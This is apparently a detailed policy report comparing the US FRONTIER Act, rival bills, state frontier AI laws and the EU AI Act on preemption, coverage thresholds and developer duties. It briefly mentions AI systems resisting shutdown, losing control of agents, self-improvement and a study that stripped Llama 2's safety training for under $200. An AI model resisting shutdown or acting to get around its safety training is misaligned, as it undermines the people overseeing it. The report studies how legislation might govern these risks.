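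The sponsors also removed whistleblower protection. Under the June draft, an employee or contractor who suffered retaliation for reporting a violation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. A successful complainant would get the job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The draft also borrowed part of the statute that protects federal employees, which covers disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an engineer who reported a dangerous but lawful practice would probably have had a claim. The FRONTIER Act instead provides for auditors, who have to request the information they review.

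Trahan published her outline of a third version on 19 November. It replaces the bar on state law with a federal minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

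### The rival proposals

Most of the competing proposals are outlines rather than bills. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. Its bipartisan backing makes it a possible alternative if Trahan and Obernolte stop working together. Beyer also co-chairs a new bipartisan AI caucus of more than two dozen House members, which plans to help write AI bills.

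Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a different SAFE AI Act as part of a broad policy framework he published in July. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would create a process, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for testing and verifying AI models, and would ban software meant to bypass their safety controls.

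The framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, prioritizes incident reporting. According to Crowell & Moring, developers would have to report promptly when they lose control of an AI agent, find that a model has dangerous hacking skills, see an important safeguard fail, or detect a system improving itself in an unsafe way. These triggers are broader than those in the July bill, which would require a developer to report a stolen model but not one that has become unexpectedly good at hacking. Anthropic, which any of these laws would regulate, published its own draft bill in October 2026. The draft has its own procedure for taking disputes to court, and it needs a member of Congress to introduce it.

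In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems through an evaluation programme. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its system. In March 2026, the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft with what appears to be the same scheme. One of its titles contains an obligation to participate and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

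The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in both houses in September 2026, goes furthest. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public. The criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The bill's scope depends heavily on whether a system must meet all of these criteria, since developers already use their models to speed up their own research. Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill against self-improving models, and Lieu plans one that would require a shutdown capability.

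These proposals reflect different views of what a safety law is for. The FRONTIER Act is meant to make developers careful as they go on releasing stronger models. Hawley and Blumenthal want the government to learn what a system can do before the public gets it, while Sanders and Casar think some systems should not exist until the country has an agency able to control them. A legislator who agrees with either pair will consider the FRONTIER Act too weak, whatever it does to state law.

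### After the midterm elections

In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. Crowell & Moring report that 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. His federal agenda includes independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protection.

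From January, Trahan will not need Obernolte's vote, or any other Republican's, to get a bill through the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Democrats will be four short if Republicans stay united. President Trump could also veto the bill. An override takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member votes, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A bill that passes the House on party lines may therefore do less to bring about a federal code than a weaker bill that Obernolte backs.

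The new majority hasn't settled who will write the legislation either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, did not rule out a select committee on AI when asked in October. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against the idea because it would take subjects away from their committees.

None of the rival proposals is close to becoming law. The Hawley-Blumenthal and Sanders-Casar bills will lapse in January, along with the FRONTIER Act, unless Congress passes them first. The Warner and Cantwell frameworks and the SAFE AI Act outline won't lapse, but they still have to be turned into bills. The prospects of all these proposals probably depend less on the details of testing or audits than on the part of the FRONTIER Act that has caused the most trouble.

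### Preemption as the central bargain

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress may also bar the states from regulating a subject altogether. This allows a trade in which AI companies accept duties they might otherwise resist in exchange for one set of rules instead of several, while supporters of regulation give up the states' freedom to act in exchange for duties that apply nationwide. Each side finds the trade attractive only if what it gets is worth what it gives up, so every change to the bar on state law reopens the argument over the duties.

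The first attempts to block state AI laws offered the states nothing in return. The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision tools, according to the New York law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025), and it contained no federal safety duties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. In November, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, and President Trump tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed. By March 2026, Republican leaders were considering attaching a ban to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

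On 11 December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over in a federal broadband programme after paying for networks. In a legislative framework released on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

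An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law harder for a state to keep. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both challenged Colorado's AI Act in court. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the act once, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure.

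A letter from the White House may have been enough to stop a frontier AI bill in Utah. HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent.

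### What each version would do to state law

The table compares the three versions of the House bill.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating the development of a model | Those placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Those less protective than the bill |
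| Stricter state laws in the same area | Displaced | Displaced | Kept |
| Expiry | After three years, unless Congress renews it | None | Full text not yet released |
| Main exceptions | General laws, common-law remedies, anything from deployment onwards | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state procurement | Full text not yet released |

The June provision, which people called a freeze, would have ended some existing state laws as well as stopping new ones. A state could not "continue in effect" a law about how developers build models, whatever the model's size. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected the provision to preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. The office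 described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than preempted, a distinction the draft itself did not make. In practice, the states would have lost their own rules, but their attorneys general could have sued under the federal ones.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July the sponsors narrowed the bar on state laws to three subjects that the federal duties also cover. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, then endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, an official of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption and the strong audit provisions.

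The July wording is still unclear. It bars states from imposing "new" obligations, but the bill does not define "new". If the word means obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, California's SB 53 survives. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, most of SB 53 might survive because it duplicates federal law, but any additional requirements would be preempted. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, which suggests that they want it to override all three. However, a court would start with the bill's text, because the summary is not law.

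The bar on state laws also covers more models for incident reporting than for transparency and audits. For transparency and audits, the text refers to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models, while the clause on incident reporting applies to safety incidents involving any AI model. A state could therefore lose the power to require incident reports about a small, specialised biology model whose developer has no federal duty to report anything. Governor Newsom worried about such models when he vetoed SB 1047.

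The clause bars state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but it does not mention laws that forbid the release of an unsafe model. Read literally, the bill would stop New York from requiring a safety framework but not from banning a dangerous release, the stronger measure that New York's legislators gave up. Developers would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and they might win. The clause does not cover state whistleblower laws either, so Californian engineers would probably keep the protection that the federal bill no longer offers.

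A federal floor avoids most of these problems, but someone has to decide which law is more protective. Some comparisons are easy. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, so the federal deadline would replace California's. The comparison is harder if a state requires developers to publish their full test results while the federal law lets them withhold details that would help an attacker. Fuller disclosure protects the public from careless developers but may expose it to criminals. Unless the statute names someone else to decide, the courts will do so case by case.

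Congress has handled a similar problem before in the Clean Air Act, which lets California set its own vehicle emission standards if the state finds them at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate" and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. Judging a state's rules as a package avoids a dispute over each clause, but it also leaves the decision to whoever runs the agency. The EPA withdrew California's waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2019 and restored it in 2022.

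### One rulebook, and the replies

The industry argues that a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it can't easily build one version for Illinois and another for Texas. Any state with a large market can then set rules for the whole country, though nobody outside the state voted for its legislators. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the House bill, adds that a patchwork of fifty laws would let China get ahead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, makes the same case against individual state bills. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, saying the bill risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

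CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because businesses would adopt AI faster. The estimate assumes that state laws slow adoption, that preemption would remove the delay, and that faster adoption would raise productivity enough to produce the revenue. CCIA chose the adoption and productivity figures itself, and no independent body has produced the total.

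Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about the FRONTIER Act, because it appeared eight months before the bill and covers the effect of state AI laws in general. Wagener's analysis found 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but MultiState counted only a dozen bills that year that dealt with frontier safety. The three frontier laws that states have enacted share most of their text, and a developer can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Displacing them would save a handful of very large companies some paperwork but would not raise hundreds of billions of dollars in tax revenue.

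The better argument for one rulebook is that the number of state frontier AI laws may grow quickly. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the midterms and have taken full control of the government in six more states. If ten states each required their own audit, developers would spend time repeating the same tests for different auditors, and the few people qualified to do the audits would have to divide their time among them. A federal floor wouldn't prevent this. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the July bill, which had a ceiling in the three areas, and it has less reason to welcome a floor.

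The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has contested each federal move. Its president, Alan Butler, argued after the December order that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The group called the White House framework "light on protection". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict, and EPIC answered that the commission can't preempt state law either. These arguments about authority are good ones against orders and policy statements, but they don't apply to a statute. Congress has the power to displace state law, so EPIC has to argue that preemption under the House bill is unwise.

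State legislators make that argument. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use such a provision to get state measures struck down in court. Narrowing the bar does not seem to have removed this danger, because the phrase "new substantive obligations" is vague. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that for two decades states acted on technology while Congress stalled. That has been true of frontier AI so far. The states have also served as a testing ground, since the House bill borrows from earlier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

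The industry wants uniform rules, and the states want to be able to act when Congress does not. A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, serves the states but leaves companies with federal duties on top of state ones. It may keep Democrats' votes, but it removes most of what Republicans and the industry were getting from the bargain. A federal ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, is the more plausible compromise if it covers only a few subjects and the federal duties that accompany it actually operate.

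### When the duties fall and the bar stands

If Congress enacts the July text and a developer persuades a court that the federal duties are unconstitutional, the court must then decide whether the rest of the statute survives, a question lawyers call severability. If only the clause on state law survives, developers would have no federal duty to publish a framework or submit to an audit, and states could not impose these duties either, leaving the public with less protection than if Congress had done nothing.

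The U.S. House of Representatives bill does not say what happens to its bar on state law if courts strike down the duties it imposes. It has no severability clause, which would tell courts to save what they can, and no clause making the bar depend on the duties. The June draft also lacked a severability clause, but its bar would have expired after three years, which limited how long it could outlast the duties. The sponsors later narrowed the bar but removed its expiry date.

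Courts usually strike down as little of a law as possible. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an unconstitutional exception from a law on automated phone calls and kept the rest. The lead opinion described a strong presumption in favour of doing so, unless Congress has written otherwise. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal ban on state-authorised sports betting along with the related provisions, because it thought Congress would not have wanted them on their own. A state could cite *Murphy* and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, according to which the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". The summary is some evidence that Congress meant the duties and the bar on state laws to go together, but a summary from one member's office carries little weight in court.

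The states have a second argument, based on *Murphy*, but it would probably fail. The Court held in that case that Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate, and that a valid preemption clause must regulate private parties. Yet it approved of a law that forbids states to regulate airline prices, because the law in effect gives airlines a right to be free of such rules. A court could likewise read the FRONTIER Act's clause as giving AI developers a right, which would be valid even without accompanying federal duties.

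How serious the problem is depends on why a court strikes down the federal duties. One likely challenge is under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content, and a developer could make a similar argument against a compulsory safety framework. But the First Amendment also binds the states. If a court struck down the federal duty to publish on those grounds, California's duty would probably be struck down too, so the public would lose little from the surviving bar on state laws.

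Defects found only in the federal scheme would do more harm. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and a developer might argue that an official with so much rulemaking power needs Senate confirmation. The bill also expressly allows court challenges claiming that its emergency powers or the Secretary's authority are unconstitutional. California's law would have no such defects, so only the bar on state laws would stop a state from filling the gap. Courts tend to fix such defects by changing who supervises the official instead of cancelling the whole scheme. They are therefore unlikely to strike down every duty at once, though a long injunction against some duties is plausible.

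The same gap can open without a lawsuit. A federal statute normally takes effect on the day it becomes law, and the clause on state law sets no later date. But large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits. If the bar covers existing laws, as the sponsors intend, California could not enforce its framework duty during that year, and no federal duty would replace it. The duty to have IVO assessments has no fixed starting date, because it begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that can do the work. If the Under Secretary never licensed such an IVO, the largest developers would not have to get an adequacy assessment, and a state that wanted to require one would have to argue that the bar did not apply.

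Drafters could close the gap by making each part of the bar on state law depend on the matching federal duty. States could not require audits while the federal audit duty was in force, but could do so again if a court blocked it or the regulator failed to start it. This would also give developers less to gain from suing. Under the July text, a company could challenge the federal duties and remain protected from state law. Under a conditional bar, defeating the federal audit duty would bring back the audits required by Illinois and perhaps other states. This would create some uncertainty, because a preliminary ruling in one case could put state laws into effect and an appeal could suspend them again.

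Trahan's floor would shrink the problem in another way, because if the federal duties disappear, almost any state law is more protective than what remains. However, the clause would have to measure state laws against the federal duties actually in force. If it measured them against the act as Congress wrote it, it could still displace a weaker state law after a court had struck down the federal duty meant to replace it.

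## Which developers are covered

Frontier AI laws apply to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than a set amount of computation. In the American texts, how heavy the duties are then depends on the developer's revenue or spending. The EU has no financial test, but the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, which makes it subject to the safety duties.

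### The thresholds

| Instrument | Training compute | Test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | None |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, with further conditions | None |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
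| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

The EU also has a lower threshold for duties on documentation and copyright, which apply to developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The safety duties start at 10^25 operations. A model that can only transcribe speech is exempt from both sets of duties, however much computation its training used. The American definition of a foundation model also requires generality, so a specialised biology model would probably fall outside every law in the table. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI,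 since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

South Korea's decree also considers how advanced a system's technology is and how widely it could affect people's safety and basic rights.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year together with that of its affiliates, which are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. New York uses the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same revenue threshold for Illinois. New York's legislators dropped an earlier test based on spending $100 million on computation, according to MultiState.

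The amounts in the FRONTIER Act are totals over three years, so the revenue test for a large developer averages less than $17 million a year. The bill also requires developers to check their status on the first day of every month. A laboratory whose revenue rose from nothing to $2 billion during 2026 would not become a large developer under California law until January 2027, but under the bill it could become one within weeks of passing both tests.

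### Estimating training compute

For a model with 49 billion active parameters and an assumed 40 trillion training tokens, the rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × tokens gives:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25

The result is just above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the American one. Developers often keep the number of tokens secret, so outsiders have to assume a number, and whether the estimate exceeds a threshold can depend on that assumption. With 30 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 8.8 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

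Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any single token. Many recent models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the active parameters, a third of the EU threshold, and 6 × 10^25 with all of them, six times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines use the formula with total parameters, but only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, a developer has to count the operations that training actually performs, which means using the active parameters.

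A developer can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 per cent of that speed for 34 days perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25 and still have followed the guidelines.

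The total also depends on which computation the law counts. Unlike the American texts, the EU guidelines expressly include computation used to generate synthetic data (training examples written by a model), unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may therefore have to report different totals for the same model to EU and US authorities.

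### Designation and rebuttal

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. The notice is usually due before training starts. In it, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards as proof, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none.

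The most promising argument for an exemption is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. As those models improve, a developer whose model is only slightly above the threshold has a better case each year. The exemption is not permanent, because the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users. After six months the developer may ask for a reassessment, but must give new reasons.

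None of the American texts has an equivalent. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If the Under Secretary learned that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a nerve agent, the bill would provide no way to cover its developer.

### Four developers in the tiers

Four invented companies show how the tests combine.

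- Brandt is a giant. It trained its latest model with 5 × 10^26 operations, and over the past 36 months it took in $80 billion and spent $60 billion on AI development.
- Quill is a laboratory with rich investors. It has spent $3 billion and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but it has no revenue and has released nothing.
- Sabine publishes the weights of its models under an open licence. Its best model is the one in the example above, at 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It took in $600 million last year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over 36 months.
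- Tolley took Sabine's model and trained it further, using 2 × 10^24 operations, to sell it to law firms.

| | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Systemic-risk duties | Large developer | Very large developer |
| Quill | Outside, if it plans no EU release | Frontier developer, basic duties | Frontier developer, basic duties |
| Sabine | Systemic-risk duties | Outside | Outside |
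| Tolley | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Brandt would have the duties of all three federal tiers, because they are cumulative, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Quill has spent three times the bill's threshold for a large developer, but it fails the revenue test and so stays in the lowest tier. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a real example of such a company, having raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The June draft would not have covered Quill at all, because it defined frontier developers as having revenue above $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted.

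Sabine meets both financial tests for a large developer, and the states' revenue test too, but these tests apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, an open licence frees a developer from some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

Tolley used about a sixth as much compute as Sabine. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Here that threshold is about 4 × 10^24 operations. If Tolley had exceeded it, Tolley would have had systemic-risk duties of its own. The Commission says few modifications may currently be this large.

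The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200 per model. But the one-third rule is only an indication. The Commission could still hold someone responsible for such a modification, because its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

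The American texts have no such fraction. California covers a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, which leaves out most modifiers. The FRONTIER Act omits the wording about the developer's own use and counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run. A start-up that fine-tuned a published model for a day could become a frontier developer under the bill if the model had already taken 2 × 10^26 operations, though the sponsors probably did not intend this.

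### How many firms each test catches

Most published counts are of models rather than developers. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The number of developers will be much smaller, since one developer may release several such models a year. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

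Financial thresholds further reduce the number of developers covered. Early commentary on the FRONTIER Act put its top tier at roughly five companies, without naming them. When South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, the country's science ministry reportedly believed that no model yet met the decree's conditions.

These figures are uncertain because developers seldom publish their training compute or spending. Counts of large developers should improve once New York and Illinois start collecting the ownership and business details their laws require these companies to file.

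### Capability that training compute misses

Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability with little computation. DeepSeek made its R1 reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to V3. It put the cost of this step at $294,000, compared with about $6 million for V3. In an experimental version, reinforcement learning alone raised the score on a mathematics competition from under 16 per cent to above 70 per cent. The laws count reinforcement learning towards a model's total training computation, but a step this small hardly changes the total. Developers have since used far more computation for reinforcement learning, so the total now reflects more of the gains.

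Computation at run time does not count towards the legal total. A user can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or run it many times and keep the best result. If a model breaks into a certain system on 3 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 per cent. The model's training compute is the same however many attempts the attacker makes. Adding run-time computation to the legal total would not work well, because it depends on the user and keeps growing after release. A fixed threshold cannot account for it, but the Commission can when it decides whether to designate a model.

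The gap is widest for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose the large model, the parent, has 500 billion parameters and took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Generating a trillion tokens of private training text with it takes about 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 10^24, operations. A small model with 30 billion parameters then trains on 20 trillion tokens, including these, which takes 3.6 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines count both of these steps but not the parent's training, so the small model's total is 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold. Including the parent's training would raise the total to about 9.5 × 10^25.

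The exclusion has some justification. If the parent's training counted, every model distilled from it would exceed the threshold, including one small enough to run on a phone. New York's legislators compromised in the bill they passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in computation. The New York State Senate's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the article containing this rule and replaced it with one that uses California's definition of a frontier model.

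California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### Splitting work between affiliates

The revenue and spending tests include affiliates so that a developer cannot avoid them by splitting into several companies. California's definition of an affiliate covers control "directly or indirectly", but the FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the Act does not treat a company as an affiliate of a subsidiary it owns directly. Brandt could move its model training into such a subsidiary, which would sell nothing, and argue that the parent's revenue does not count. If a court agreed, the subsidiary would drop from the highest tier to the lowest. A court would probably reject a reading that makes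 the tests so easy to avoid, but Congress could prevent the argument by copying California's wording.

Even a well-drafted definition groups companies together only when they are linked by control. A cloud company that owns 30 per cent of a laboratory and supplies its chips may not control it, and the law then treats the two companies' revenue and spending separately.

The affiliate rules also combine affiliates' money but not their computation. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and its sister company adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used that much, so under California's wording neither may be a frontier developer. The Commission's guidelines handle this case better because they treat any later training on the original developer's behalf as work on the same model.

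### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue that the law should cover companies instead of individual models, for example based on their annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as a possible threshold. In their view, much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, such as how it protects its weights and uses unreleased models, and a law that regulates one model at a time can miss this. Spending also covers every route to greater capability, including the reinforcement learning and synthetic data that a compute total measures badly. A small company can also tell that it is exempt without calculating anything.

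One objection to a threshold based only on a company's spending is that spending does not measure danger either. A car maker could spend a billion dollars a year on self-driving software without ever training a model that could help someone build a weapon, while a small firm might distil such a model for a few million. The threshold would burden the car maker and miss the small firm. The law could easily exclude the car maker by counting only spending on general-purpose models. Covering the small firm is harder, and the problem gets worse as training methods improve.

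The FRONTIER Act has a compute test and a spending test, but it applies the spending test only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. A company could spend $20 billion and avoid every duty by keeping each of its models at 9 × 10^25 operations. Congress could close this gap, and bring in Sabine, by covering any developer that either trains a model above 10^26 operations or spends $1 billion on general-purpose models over 36 months.

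The revenue condition is harder to defend. It is presumably meant to spare companies that could not afford to comply, but a company that has spent $1 billion on development can afford an audit. Without the condition, Quill would count as a large developer. A small firm with a dangerous distilled model would still fall outside both tests, and covering it would require a designation power like the Commission's and a regulator able to find the model.

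## What developers must do and who checks it

The duties in the EU, the three American states and the FRONTIER Act are similar. The texts differ on whether someone outside the company sets a minimum standard for its safety framework, and on who checks what the company reports about itself.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
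|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Sent to the regulator | Published | Published | Published, from January 2028 | Published |
| Outside minimum | General duty to assess and reduce risk | None | Possible by rule | None | Set by rule |
| Security of weights | Separate duty | Part of framework | Part of framework | Part of framework | Part of framework |
| Report on a new model | Sent to the regulator | Published | Published | Published | Published |
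| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | General EU directive | In the act | None in the act | In the act | None |
| Outside check | Regulator, outside evaluators | None | Oversight office | Yearly audit from 2028 | Yearly audit; IVO for the largest |

### The framework

A large developer in California must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists them. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models used only in-house. New York requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster. Illinois copied the list too, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial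 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require a framework until January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

The FRONTIER Act lists nine subjects but omits safeguards. One item requires the developer to review the results of "such mitigation", but no earlier item covers mitigation, so the drafters may have deleted a line by accident. The bill's definition of a framework does mention mitigation, and the Under Secretary could require it by rule.

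Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, turns Article 55 into ten commitments, the first of which is to adopt a safety framework.

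A developer that signs the safety chapter must examine four risks for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The American definitions of catastrophic risk do not list manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines tiers, usually by what the model can do, and states in advance which tiers it will accept. If a model falls outside the accepted tiers, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. The developer sends its framework to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, and publishes a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risk. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show by other means that it meets them.

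### The developer's own promises and an outside minimum

Suppose Brandt, the fictional large developer, promises in its framework not to release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a nerve agent by more than a tenth. A rival promises only to "weigh expert advice" on chemical weapons. Both then release models that raise that chance by a fifth. The models are equally dangerous, but only Brandt has broken SB 53, so the law rewards the developer that made the vaguer promise.

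Brandt can also change its promise. California and Illinois allow 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, and the FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for the justification. Brandt could therefore relax its nerve-agent limit, release the model the next day and publish its justification weeks later.

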